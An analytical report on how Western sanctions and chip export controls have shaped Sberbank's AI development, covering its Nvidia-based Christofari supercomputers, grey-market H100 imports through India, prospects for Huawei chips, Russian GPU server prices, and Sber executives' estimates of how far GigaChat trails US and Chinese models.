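# How Western sanctions have affected Sber's AI development and access to computing power

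## Sber's Nvidia supercomputers and the restrictions of 2022

Sber is the trading name of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Russian state owns just over half of it, and German Gref, a former economy minister, has run it since 2007. Under Gref, the bank has expanded into cloud computing, online shopping, streaming and artificial intelligence. In 2023 it released GigaChat, its family of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can produce new text). Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Sber had built its AI work on two supercomputers that used chips from the American company Nvidia. Western governments then cut the bank off from much of Western finance and, separately, stopped the legal sale of advanced chips to Russia as a whole. "The sanctions" are too simple an explanation for all of Sber's later lag in AI, because the two sets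 of measures worked in different ways and neither shut down the supercomputers Sber already had.

### GPUs, training and inference

A GPU, or graphics processor, does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit neural networks, because running one mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which can also be done as many simple calculations at once. Russian speakers often call a GPU a "graphics card" or "video card."

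To train a language model, a program predicts the next piece of a text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over billions or trillions of pieces of text. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs working together for weeks. They have to keep exchanging results, so the network between them matters almost as much as the chips.

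Inference means running the finished model to answer users' questions. Answering one question takes far less hardware than training, and separate servers can handle separate users, but the total computing power needed grows with the number of questions. A company short of GPUs therefore has to divide them between serving customers and training its next model.

A GPU's memory also limits the size of the model it can hold. A common format stores each parameter in two bytes, so a GPU with 32 gigabytes can hold at most 16 billion parameters, and one with 80 gigabytes at most 40 billion, with no room left for the calculation itself. Training takes several times more memory per parameter. Engineers can split a larger model across many chips, but the chips must then exchange more data.

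### Christofari and Christofari Neo

Sberbank unveiled its first AI supercomputer in November 2019 and named it Christofari, after the first customer of Russia's first savings bank. The bank and its cloud subsidiary, SberCloud, created it with Nvidia from DGX-2 servers, each of which holds 16 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Outside customers could rent time on it through SberCloud starting on 12 December.

Christofari Neo followed in November 2021 with the newer A100 chip. Sber's announcement, published by Financial IT as *Sber Presents Its New Supercomputer, Christofari Neo* (2021), stressed the 80 gigabytes of memory on each GPU, which lets users work with large models. According to ICT.Moscow's *Sberbank Presents its Second Supercomputer Christofari Neo* (2021), the company called it suitable for training and running transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Sber's own SberDevices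 and Sber AI teams got access first. Other customers could use it through SberCloud's ML Space platform from 1 December, less than three months before the invasion.

TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists both machines. It does not give the number of servers or GPUs, but its core counts are enough to work out both. They include CPU cores and the GPUs' internal units (80 in a V100, 108 in an A100). A DGX-2 server has 48 CPU cores and 16 V100s, so it counts as 48 + 16 × 80 = 1,328 cores, and Christofari's 99,600 cores correspond to exactly 75 servers. A DGX A100 server has 128 CPU cores and eight A100s, so it counts as 128 + 8 × 108 = 992 cores, and Christofari Neo's 98,208 cores correspond to exactly 99 servers.

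| | Christofari | Christofari Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2019 | November 2021 |
| Servers (nodes), from core count | 75 | 99 |
| GPUs, from core count | 1,200 V100 | 792 A100 |
| Memory per GPU | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Measured speed | 6.67 petaflops | 11.95 petaflops |
| Theoretical peak | 8.79 petaflops | 14.91 petaflops |
| TOP500 rank at debut | 29th | 43rd |
| TOP500 rank, November 2021 | 72nd | 43rd |
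| TOP500 rank, June 2026 | 256th | 167th |

The total for the second machine fits the "more than 700" A100s in Data Center Dynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia*.

A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The speeds come from LINPACK, a test that solves equations using high-precision numbers, whereas AI training can use much less precise ones. Naumov (2023) put Christofari Neo's "special AI performance" at 495 petaflops in *Суперкомпьютеры в облаке* ("Supercomputers in the Cloud"), presented at a Russian supercomputing conference in September 2023. That figure is 99 servers multiplied by the five petaflops of AI performance Nvidia advertised for each DGX A100, so it confirms the server count but is a theoretical maximum, not a measured speed.

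Sber's machines were big by Russian standards. Christofari debuted at 29th in the world in TOP500 (2019). TOP500 (2021) ranked Christofari Neo 43rd, behind three systems owned by the internet company Yandex. ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021) counted seven Russian systems on that list, five of which belonged to Yandex and Sber.

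Both machines have since fallen far down the rankings. In the June edition of TOP500 (2026), Christofari Neo ranked 167th, and the accompanying energy-efficiency table gives Christofari's overall rank as 256th. The November edition of TOP500 (2026) added only 27 new systems, a record low, so the two machines are unlikely to have fallen much further. Any supercomputer left unchanged for five years drops like this, because the list carries old scores forward while others install new hardware, so the drop alone doesn't show damage from sanctions. A machine belonging to the atomic energy commission of France, which was not under sanctions, ranked one place above Christofari Neo in 2021 and was still one place above it in June 2026, at 166th.

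Others have been able to buy newer Nvidia chips in the meantime. In the TOP500 ranking, two systems in Kazakhstan, at 104th and 122nd, use the H200, a much later chip than the A100, and one at Uzbekistan's digital ministry, at 320th, uses the still newer B200. Sber's two entries still have their original speeds and core counts. However, TOP500 is voluntary, and a company with reason to hide its purchases would not submit them.

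### How much of the machines was Nvidia's

Nvidia supplied Sber with software as well as GPUs. Christofari ran on a version of the Ubuntu operating system that Nvidia supported, with Nvidia's drivers, its CUDA toolkit (the software through which programs use the GPU), and its libraries for neural networks and for communication between chips. The network hardware came from Mellanox, which Nvidia bought in 2020. Naumov said in 2023 that Cloud.ru, formerly SberCloud, also had SHARP working, a Mellanox technique in which network switches add up results as they pass between servers. Sber's DGX A100 system was also a standard size, with the same 98,208 cores as Korea Telecom's.

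This made both machines quick to build, with Christofari taking less than a year. It also meant that Nvidia, an American company, supplied nearly every part that mattered for AI except the CPUs, which came from two other American companies, Intel for the first machine and AMD for the second.

### The restrictions in order

Sber had been under milder sanctions since 2014, when the United States and the European Union restricted its access to their capital markets after Russia annexed Crimea. It was still able to build both supercomputers with Nvidia.

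On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States acted against both Sberbank and Russia as a whole. The measure against the bank was Directive 2, from the Treasury's sanctions office, which listed Sberbank first in the annex (OFAC, 2022). It barred American banks from opening or maintaining correspondent accounts for Sberbank and from processing its transactions (Rietbroek, 2022). Foreign banks use these accounts to send and receive dollars. The ban took effect on 26 March and covered 25 subsidiaries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Correspondent and Payable-Through Account and Transaction Processing Sanctions on Sberbank*. Access to dollars mattered because Russian financial institutions traded about $46 billion of foreign exchange a day, 80 percent of it in dollars (U.S. Treasury, 2022). An American company could in principle still deal with Sberbank if it found another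 way to get paid, because the directive did not yet freeze the bank's assets.

The measure against the country was a set of export controls from the US Commerce Department. From the same day, anyone sending Russia a wide range of listed electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment needed a licence, and the department's policy was to refuse most applications. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment can also need an American licence, even if it never enters the United States. The rule matters for chips like the A100, which Nvidia designs in California and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. The EU and Britain introduced their own bans on high-technology exports to Russia within days.

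In early March 2022, Nvidia said it had stopped selling to Russia, without waiting to test the details of the restrictions. It closed all its Russian operations in October.

On 6 April, the U.S. Treasury (2022) announced that it was "fully blocking" Sberbank and 42 of its subsidiaries. Blocking sanctions freeze the target's property under U.S. jurisdiction and forbid Americans from dealing with the target. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Intensifies Russia Sanctions in Response to Bucha Charges in Ukraine* points out that they also apply to any company in which Sberbank holds 50 percent or more, whether or not the Treasury has listed it. The sanctions therefore covered SberCloud, which operated the supercomputers, as long as Sberbank held at least half of it.

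Britain had already barred Sberbank from clearing payments in sterling, and it froze the bank's assets in the same week, as RMA's *New U.S. Sanctions Target Sberbank and Alfabank* (2022) reported. The EU acted more slowly, removing Sberbank in June from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, and freezing its assets in July.

In late August the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the A100, its successor the H100, or systems containing either chip to China or Russia. This changed little for Russia, since Nvidia said in its disclosure that it did not sell to customers there. The requirement mattered more for China, where Nvidia had a large business and where a Russian buyer might have looked next.

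### Sanctions on the bank, controls on the country

The export controls on Russia were enough by themselves to stop Sber from legally buying new Nvidia hardware. Without the sanctions on the bank, Sber could have paid Nvidia in dollars from an account in New York, but the chips would still have needed a licence that the Commerce Department meant to refuse. If the bank sanctions had been the only restriction, Nvidia could not have sold to Sber, but it could have sold to a Russian distributor or to Yandex, which Washington did not block in 2022. A100s would then have been on sale in Moscow for roubles, and Sber would have had a fair chance of buying or renting some.

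The sanctions on Sber itself affected its remaining routes to computing power. A Chinese chipmaker that used no American technology could ignore the export controls, but might still refuse to supply Sber for fear of losing its own access to dollars. Middlemen would have difficulty taking payment from a blocked bank. The American export rules of 2022 covered goods, software and technology, and did not generally treat remote use of a computer as an export. A Russian firm that was not blocked could therefore have sought to rent GPUs in a foreign data centre without breaking those rules, but the sanctions barred American cloud companies from serving Sber.

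Prokopenko (2023), in *Coping with Technology Sanctions in the Russian Financial Sector*, made a similar distinction for Russian banks in general, between "infrastructure" sanctions on payments and "technology" sanctions on hardware and software. She judged that the infrastructure sanctions only temporarily affected how smoothly the banks ran, while the technology sanctions significantly limited their growth. She also reported that in October 2022 the Russian government itself banned banks from using foreign software, even where no domestic equivalent existed. Some of the engineering time that Russian banks lost after 2022 was therefore spent complying with their own government's rules.

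### The machines already in place

GPUs can run without their maker's permission, and the software Sber had already installed kept working. In September 2023, Naumov, who headed Cloud.ru's supercomputer business, was still presenting both Christofari supercomputers as a service for customers, with 24-hour technical support.

Sber first lost vendor support, which ended in practice with Nvidia's exit. The blocking of Sberbank in April would have legally ended it anyway. Prokopenko wrote that half of Russian companies lost technical support after the war began, and she listed Intel and AMD among the firms whose departure hurt the banks. Naumov was upbeat about the loss. His slide listed the departure of Western vendors and then the company's answers, which included a stronger in-house team, more software of its own and the line "We repair the vendors' hardware!" This was a sales talk, and he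 gave no failure rates, but it suggests that losing support affected Cloud.ru more by requiring extra skilled labour than by putting machines out of use.

Spare parts are a harder problem because the export controls also cover replacement A100s. An operator without a legal supply can strip one server to repair others, but each server stripped would remove about one percent of Christofari Neo's computing power. Prokopenko expected Russian banks to replace failing equipment with used Western products or Chinese substitutes.

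The restrictions most affected Sber's ability to expand its computing power. Sber had gone from V100s to A100s in two years, and at that pace a third machine, with H100s, would have been due around the end of 2023, but Nvidia could not legally supply it. Naumov's slides from September 2023 showed the same speeds that Sber had announced in 2019 and 2021. Any GPUs that Sber added after February 2022 had to be obtained in some way other than a lawful order from Nvidia.

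## What trade and supply reports show about chips reaching Russia

In *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank published seventeen months after the export controls took effect, Urusov (2023) predicted that the computing power of Russian companies and state agencies "will continue to decrease." He did not expect Russia to make its own replacements. Russia's two designers of server processors, MCST and Baikal Electronics, had relied on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and TSMC stopped deliveries almost as soon as the war began. Chinese factories risked American penalties if they took over the work, and moving a chip to a different factory is only slightly easier than designing a new one. He also doubted that imports would fill the gap. The Russian government had allowed parallel imports, which are goods brought in without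 the brand owner's permission, but he thought servers were much harder to get this way than desktop computer parts.

Urusov was right about Russian production. *Sovereign cyberpunk*, a 2025 investigation by the independent Russian outlet The Insider, found that "Russian-made" servers still ran on Intel and AMD processors. His forecast about imports has held up less well. The Insider cites a count of 35,000 servers delivered to Russia in 2024, and the business newspaper Kommersant reported that commercial data centres had room for 81,000 racks by the end of that year, up from 43,000 in 2019. Neither figure measures computing power, and some of the new racks date from before the war, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a steady decline. Urusov also considered only CPUs, not GPUs, which began arriving in large numbers less than a year later.

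### Eight thousand H100s from India

In October 2024, Bloomberg News published an analysis of records from ImportGenius and NBD, two firms that compile trade data. According to the extract reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024), the Mumbai drugmaker Shreya exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024, for about $300 million. Dell builds this model for AI, with either Nvidia or AMD chips. Specifications were available for 998 of the servers, all of which had Nvidia's H100 chips. Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S., imported them. The United States and the EU restrict exports of such servers to Russia, but India has not joined their sanctions, and TechSpot noted that the exports were legal under Indian trade rules.

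An XE9680 holds eight GPUs, so the 998 servers contained 7,984 H100s. The other 113 would add up to 904 more chips from Nvidia or AMD. Christofari Neo has 792 A100s, about a tenth as many GPUs as the 998 servers. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so the identified H100s had roughly 30 times Christofari Neo's theoretical peak. A buyer with 99 of these servers would have had as many GPUs as Christofari Neo and about three times its theoretical peak.

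However, the 8,000 GPUs could all be used to train one large model only if a single buyer had them. If twenty buyers had shared them equally, each would have had about 400. That is still more theoretical computing power than Christofari Neo has, but far less than a leading AI company uses.

The shipments were also concentrated in a short period. Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia* reported that Shreya and a second company at the same address had exported a total of $434 million in high-tech goods to Russia since February 2022. The servers sent in those five months would make up about two-thirds of that. An annual rate based on the 7,984 H100s would therefore be unreliable, because this supplier may have stopped after the publicity and others may have taken its place.

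### Who ended up with the servers

Sber is not among the importers named in the records, and the published accounts of Bloomberg's analysis do not name a final user. According to Tom's Hardware, Main Chain received most of Shreya's exports. It was registered only in January 2023, and its director had previously run small tourism companies. Main Chain was presumably buying for someone else, but the trade data do not show for whom.

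The Insider tried to trace a related trade further along the supply chain, in processors, motherboards and storage drives for servers rather than GPUs. On paper, many of these parts went to mid-sized resellers, but The Insider concluded that nearly all of them ended up with a few large systems integrators, which assemble and install computer systems for big customers. A footnote in The Insider lists Main Chain with five other importers, and these six apparently handled more than half of Russia's imports of storage devices. If so, Main Chain was a general supplier to the server market, and its name on a shipment is weak evidence of who the final customer was.

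The Insider's investigation mentions Sberbank only as one of the financial institutions that buy "vast quantities of servers." It does not connect the bank to any particular shipment, and concedes that following each part from customs to its final user is "virtually impossible." It bases its conclusions about the integrators on the inference that if a few companies dominate the supply of a certain kind of server, they have probably handled most of the parts.

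One could make the same argument about Sber. It has the money and is one of the few Russian companies that train large language models, so it would be a little surprising if none of the H100s had reached it. But Yandex trains such models too, and ministries, universities and defence companies also have uses for AI servers. The argument makes Sber a plausible buyer but doesn't show how many it bought, if any.

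Reporters have linked imported chips to a specific computer in at least one Russian institution. The Insider's *Moscow State University's new supercomputer, controlled by Putin's daughter* relayed findings by the outlet T-invariant that the university's MSU-270 supercomputer contains Nvidia chips imported through grey channels. There seems to be no comparable public report about Sber.

### Chinese chips

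On 20 May 2026, during Vladimir Putin's visit to China, Gref told Russian state television that he hoped Sber would "be able to use Chinese microchips for GigaChat." He did not say which ones, Bryanski reported for Reuters. The obvious candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950 family, which Reuters called the most advanced Chinese chip, though still behind Nvidia's H200.

The family comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, the 950PR falls between the H100 and the H200 at inference. It is best at the first stage of answering, when the model reads the user's question and any accompanying documents. The 950DT, which has 144 gigabytes of memory, is meant for training, and Huawei did not expect to ship it until the last quarter of 2026. The chip on sale when Gref spoke would mainly have helped Sber serve GigaChat's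 users, though it could have helped training indirectly by freeing Nvidia GPUs from that work.

Huawei planned to make 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026. SMIC, which manufactures the chip, was having trouble getting enough working chips from each silicon wafer. According to Tom's Hardware, a processor takes about eight months to finish from the start of the wafer, so one started on the day of Gref's interview would be ready around January 2027. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had already committed $5.6 billion to orders, and Alibaba and Tencent were also buying.

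These rivals are a reason to expect delay, but a cluster of 8,000 chips would take only about one percent of Huawei's planned production for the year. Huawei or the Chinese government could make room for an order of that size if they wanted to, so the priority they give Sber matters at least as much as how many chips other buyers want. Sber would also need skilled engineers and time to adapt software written for Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's own tools.

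The Insider reported that VTB, another Russian bank, has been switching to Chinese GPUs since March 2026. The United States put VTB under blocking sanctions in February 2022, so such sanctions evidently do not rule out these purchases. Sber does not appear to have announced a purchase or test of Ascend chips since Gref's remark.

In September 2026, the Russian technology site CNews reported that Chinese makers had raised prices for new AI chips by up to 50 percent in two months as memory costs rose. Two months later, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* ("Russia Seeks a Replacement for Nvidia") said Russian companies were still suffering from "microchip hunger," even though the number of Chinese alternatives was growing.

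### What a GPU server costs in Russia

In October 2026, Oleg Lyubimov, who runs the cloud company Selectel, said at a company conference that a server with Nvidia chips for running modern AI models cost at least $1 million in Russia, compared with $450,000 to $500,000 for a similar one in the United States. This is the clearest estimate of what the export controls cost a Russian buyer. Antipov (2026) reported the figures in *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* ("Nvidia Servers for Russian AI Rise to a Million Dollars"). Lyubimov also said that Nvidia had begun checking its exports more closely in the middle of the year. Such servers could still reach Russia, but getting round the controls had become more expensive.

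On these figures, a Russian company gets at most half as many servers for its money as an American one. Some of the difference may be ordinary freight and tax, but most of it is probably the price of avoiding the controls. Comparing the two countries separates the effect of sanctions from the worldwide rise in hardware prices, which affects buyers in both. But the estimate comes from one executive, Lyubimov, whose company rents out servers and who argued at the same event that renting was a better deal than buying.

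Much of the rise in Russian server prices comes from higher memory prices rather than sanctions. Lyubimov estimated that the average server had more than doubled in price in a year, mainly because memory modules cost five to seven times as much, and he said the situation was similar around the world. CNews had reported in August that server prices had risen by a quarter in six months, and it also blamed the memory shortage. A manager at another cloud company, Reg.Oblako, told Antipov that GPUs had roughly doubled in price over the year, and warned against applying a single estimate to the whole market.

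Rents have also risen, though it is harder to say by how much. In CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026) ("GPU Servers Are Becoming Scarce Because of Demand for AI"), the supplier Gigant put the average monthly cost of dedicated GPU infrastructure at 2.3 million roubles (about $28,000 at November's exchange rate) in the first five months of 2026, 64 percent more than a year earlier. Lyubimov, however, estimated that cloud prices in general had risen only 10 to 15 percent, because providers were passing on their costs slowly. Both estimates could be right if customers were renting more GPUs each than before, which would raise the average bill faster than the price per GPU.

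Gigant expected shortages, higher prices and longer delivery times to become one of the main limits on companies' AI projects in 2027. It attributed this to growing demand, as banks, manufacturers and others moved from trials of AI to everyday use. Gigant is a supplier and gains if customers hurry to order, so its forecast may be exaggerated. Still, Gigant and Selectel both describe a market where GPUs are available to those who can pay and wait, and Sber can do both better than almost any other Russian company. Higher prices probably force Sber to give up fewer projects than a small developer would, but they still reduce the number of GPUs it can buy with a given budget.

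### "The whole technology stack"

On 23 October 2026, Gref told a conference of Sber's corporate university that in 2027 the bank would show the world that a country under unprecedented sanctions can develop "the whole technology stack." A technology stack is the set of layers that a digital product depends on. For AI, these run from chips and data centres up to models and applications, so Gref's promise, taken literally, includes developing GPUs, not just buying them.

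But Gref did not list any hardware. In ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк в 2027 году покажет, как можно развивать весь технологический стек* (2026) ("Sberbank Will Show in 2027 How to Develop the Whole Technology Stack"), his remark follows comments about new tools and an economy of AI agents. *Греф анонсировал технологический прорыв Сбербанка в 2027 году* ("Gref Announces a Technological Breakthrough by Sberbank in 2027") (Карпенко, 2026) also mentions robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world. Readers have to infer the hardware plans from other announcements.

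Sber's most concrete plan is to build its own data centres, which Gref announced at the bank's investor day on 12 November. He said Sber might also buy companies in that business, Kommersant reported. Data centres would provide the power and cooling that Sber would need in any case, but it would still need a supplier for the GPUs.

On 28 November, Sber also presented a prototype of its own processor, which does some of its calculations with light instead of electricity. According to Kommersant, it runs at 600 megahertz and performs more than one trillion operations a second. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is rated at 312 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. Prototypes are usually slow, and Sber intends the design for cheaper, more energy-efficient inference, so speed is not the only thing that matters. But a chip at this stage will not replace Nvidia's GPUs in 2027, and certainly not for training.

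Sber's largest commitment is to conventional chipmaking. In January 2026 it bought 41.9 percent of Element, Russia's biggest electronics manufacturer, for 27 billion roubles, and it raised its stake to 49.8 percent in the summer. The company Sber used for the purchase has become the United Microelectronics Company, which is supposed to bring the country's chip factories together. In the strategy that Sber sent to the government in September, which CNews obtained, projected investment totals 1.101 trillion roubles by 2036, or about $13 billion over roughly ten years for the whole national industry. By comparison, ByteDance's order for one model of Huawei chip was worth more than 40 percent of that amount.

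Element mostly serves defence and industrial customers. Tom's Hardware reported that Russia's most advanced chipmaking programme aims to reach the 65-nanometre process by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading factories. In July, Vedomosti reported on a review by Russia's RISC-V Alliance, an industry group formed around an open standard for chip design. According to the review, Russia has little chance of catching up in general-purpose GPUs for training large models, but specialised inference chips for factories and robots are more promising.

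According to CNews, a working group under a government commission proposed in October allowing foreign GPUs in critical infrastructure and state information systems because Russian ones were lacking. Russian law counts banking as critical infrastructure, so Russian rules as well as US ones may have been limiting what Sber could install in some of its systems. The "whole stack" of 2027 is therefore likely to consist of Sber's own models, software, robots and data centres, running mostly on foreign chips.

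### Sber's own holdings

Trade records can show how many servers crossed a border, what the exporter charged, which companies signed for them and part of the route they took. Militarnyi's *Indian Pharmaceutical Company Linked to $300M Electronics Shipment to Russia* noted that the documents for at least 834 of the Dell servers listed Malaysia as the country of origin. The records do not show who used the servers after delivery.

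These reports also miss many chips. The illicit trade with China is much larger, and investigators have had more evidence to work with there. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Evidence from indictments and the press pointed to nearly 300,000. The H100s known to have gone to Russia through India equal about 1.2 percent of the median estimate for China. Russia has probably received more, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for it, and its ratio of hidden to documented chips may differ from China's.

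The most direct description of Sber's own equipment is one sentence in Tom's Hardware's article on Gref's remark, which says the bank relies on stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian hardware. The article gives no source or quantities, and its description of Sber as already relying on Chinese chips is a little odd, because the bank's chief executive was hoping that same week to be able to use them. Andrei Belevtsev, who heads technology at Sber, has refused to discuss suppliers. On the trade evidence alone, Sber could have received anywhere from none to most of the 7,984 H100s.

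## What Gref and his colleagues say about shortages and lag

In April 2023, a year after the United States froze Sberbank's assets, Gref told the upper house of Russia's parliament that the bank still depended "first and foremost" on hardware. He called graphics cards for high-performance computing "probably the most critical position," Marrow reported in *Russia's Sberbank CEO names graphics cards as trickiest hardware to replace*. Gref said Sber had largely freed itself from imported software, though replacing complex systems such as those of Germany's SAP would take another two or three years. He was counting on Chinese production for chips, and still was in May 2026.

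Within weeks, Sber's technology chief, Andrei Belevtsev, gave a different account in an interview published on 4 May in Reuters' *Sberbank's tech push shows Russia's growing reliance on its top bank*. He said 85 percent of the world's technology vendors had refused to work with Russia in 2022, "but this in no way affected our work." He acknowledged restrictions on some chips but would not say how Sber got them or whether it used parallel imports. He said every company has "its commercial secrets, suppliers and supply chains."

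Later that month, Gref told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Sber no longer had "critical dependencies on Western suppliers in any business area." He added that the upheaval had brought Sber new partners, "particularly in the East." The Russian software association RUSSOFT relayed the interview in *Sberbank has no critical dependencies on Western suppliers* (2023).

Gref's two statements are compatible only if read narrowly. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Russia, so it could no longer cut Sber off, and the machines Sber owned kept running. But Nvidia's GPUs were still the hardest to replace, and Sber had no obvious new source of them that spring. The difference between the statements is therefore probably due more to the change of audience than to any change in supply. Russian lawmakers can support spending on domestic chips, while Chinese companies may hesitate to work with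 a bank in difficulty. A year later, Gref described Sber to another Chinese audience as "a global leader in the development of AI," in Yuan's *Sber cuts out its own path in world of artificial intelligence* (2024), published by China Daily.

The April statement is the better evidence because Gref was admitting a weakness. Belevtsev's silence on suppliers is harder to interpret, since he would have had reason to protect a middleman from American penalties however many GPUs Sber was buying.

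### Six months, or twelve, or one

Gref does not seem to have given a public figure for the lag in 2023. In November 2024, he told a financial conference that Russian AI was 6 to 18 months behind the products of OpenAI and Google, according to www1.ru's *Названы причины отставания российских ИИ-решений от OpenAI и Google* (2024) ("Reasons Named for Russian AI's Lag Behind OpenAI and Google"). Alexander Vedyakhin, his first deputy, told Reuters the next month that Russia was six to nine months behind the United States and China, as the Ghanaian Times reported in *Russia will boost AI clout despite West's sanctions*. Vedyakhin gave the same range a year later in Reuters' *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss* (2025), but now expected Russia's disadvantage in computing to grow, especially because of sanctions.

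At Sber's business breakfast in St Petersburg in June 2026, Gref put the AI gap with China at six to eight months and called it "not critical." He said the main cause was a lack of computing capacity. The quotation is in CEOInterviews' *Herman Gref on AI development gap*.

Gref sounded gloomier on 23 September at GigaConf, Sber's own technology conference. "We are still behind, and I'm afraid this lag will persist," he said in remarks carried by the radio station Govorit Moskva. He added that, by all estimates, Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones. According to the technology magazine Kompyuterra, he also said that China trailed the United States by about as much, because American companies had even more compute, and that Russian work was otherwise as good as China's.

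Two of his colleagues estimated the lag in October. Anton Frolov, the senior vice-president in charge of generative AI, told the state news service Vesti that Russia was about six months behind China and perhaps twelve behind the best American models. Dmitry Solntsev, who runs Sberbank's Siberian division, told a forum in Novosibirsk that GigaChat was only a month behind the latest version of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, after starting a year behind, according to Век's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026) ("GigaChat Is Only a Month Behind DeepSeek, Says Head of Sberbank's Siberian Bank").

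| Date | Speaker | Behind the US | Behind China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Gref | 6–18 months | no figure |
| December 2024 | Vedyakhin | 6–9 months | 6–9 months |
| November 2025 | Vedyakhin | 6–9 months | 6–9 months |
| June 2026 | Gref | about 12–14 months (sum of his two gaps) | 6–8 months |
| September 2026 | Gref | about 12 months (sum of his two gaps) | about 6 months |
| October 2026 | Frolov | about 12 months | about 6 months |
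| October 2026 | Solntsev | no figure | about 1 month (DeepSeek only) |

The table shows no clear trend. Gref's 2026 figures for the United States fall in the middle of his 2024 range, which was so wide that the lag could have halved or doubled and still been within it. Vedyakhin's and Frolov's figures suggest that the American lead has grown, but they are impressions from two different people.

None of these speakers explained how he measured the lag. One way is to compare when GigaChat and a rival's model first reached the same score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Dubow did this in *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (The Moscow Times, 2025) and found that American models had reached GigaChat MAX's score more than a year before Sber presented that model in November 2024. That fits the upper half of the range Gref gave the same month.

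Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the test and the rival chosen. In the November 2025 interview, Vedyakhin also said that a preview of GigaChat Ultra was on a par with "ChatGPT 5.0." OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August, so this would make the lag about three months, not six to nine. Solntsev's estimate of one month may reflect the timing of DeepSeek's releases. If a lab has not released a new model for half a year, a competitor can nearly catch up with its latest one while still trailing other Chinese labs.

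A lag measured this way is also the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, which can differ from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's. Suppose a leader improves by two points a month and a follower by one, and the follower is now 12 points behind. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago, but the follower will need 12 months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have improved further by then.

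In November 2026, Gref said that AI progress had become two to three times faster that year, according to РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026) ("Gref Notes Progress in AI Development in 2026"). If so, being six months behind now means missing as much progress as being 12 to 18 months behind did before. Sber could therefore report the same lag in months every year while its models fell further behind in capability.

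### Why parallel experiments matter

Gref said at GigaConf that whoever can run many experiments in parallel is now winning. Developers cannot tell in advance which network design, settings or training method will work best, so they train small models to compare the options and use the best ones in the next large model. More GPUs let them compare more options at the same time.

Suppose one idea in twenty is a real improvement and each takes a week to test. A lab that can test five ideas at a time has a 23 percent chance of finding at least one improvement in a given week, and waits 4.4 weeks on average for the first. A lab that can test twenty at a time has a 64 percent chance and waits 1.6 weeks on average. Each improvement becomes the starting point for the next round, so the advantage grows. The real numbers are unknown, but this is a sound reason to expect a lab with fewer GPUs to progress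 more slowly, even if its engineers are just as good.

The argument is weaker where other labs publish their results. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers release models and describe how they built them, so Sber can adopt a working design without repeating the failed experiments that led to it. Its lag might then settle at roughly the time it takes to read about a method, reproduce it and train a new model. That would explain why the estimates have stayed near six months for two years instead of growing. It would also mean that any Russian lab with less compute than its rivals would trail by some months, whatever the reason for its shortage.

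Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, was less worried about model size at the same conference. He argued that making models bigger and better runs into limits, and that how people use a model is becoming "much more important." That view is convenient for the government of a country short of GPUs, but it can still be right for much of a bank's work, such as sorting customer complaints, which doesn't require the best model.

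### Frolov's hundredfold saving

Frolov blamed the lag mainly on limited access to advanced AI chips, which he said Americans had effectively monopolised. But he also saw an advantage in being behind, because it let Russian developers optimise their work and spend less. Sber does things "not 10, I think, but 100 times cheaper," he told Vesti.

The first part of this is plausible, because a follower avoids many dead ends and can wait for costs to fall. In the same month that he spoke of faster progress, Gref said AI models had become 13 times cheaper during 2026 (РИА Новости, *ИИ-модели подешевели в 13 раз, заявил Греф*, 2026, "AI Models Have Become 13 Times Cheaper, Gref Says"). If the cost of developing a given model fell equally fast, building it six months later would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6, and building it a year later would cut it by a factor of 13. Sber's engineers would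 still have to cut the cost by a further factor of between 8 and 28 to reach 100. Frolov did not say what he was comparing or give a budget for either side.

His claim is also hard to reconcile with his explanation of the lag. If Sber needed only a hundredth of its rivals' compute for the same result, it could keep up with a lab that had a hundred times as many GPUs. Either the gap in GPUs is even larger than that, or the saving applies only to some tasks, such as adapting a finished model to Russian.

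### Yandex's complaint

At a cybersecurity conference on 29 September 2026, Alexander Krainov, director of AI development at Yandex, warned that unequal access to compute would cause Russia to lag in AI, the radio station Business FM reported. Participants expected the gap to widen. Gref also spoke there, and Krainov agreed with him that developing Russian AI under present conditions was very hard. Krainov's account is a partial check on Gref's, since Yandex competes with Sber and has no reason to make excuses for it.

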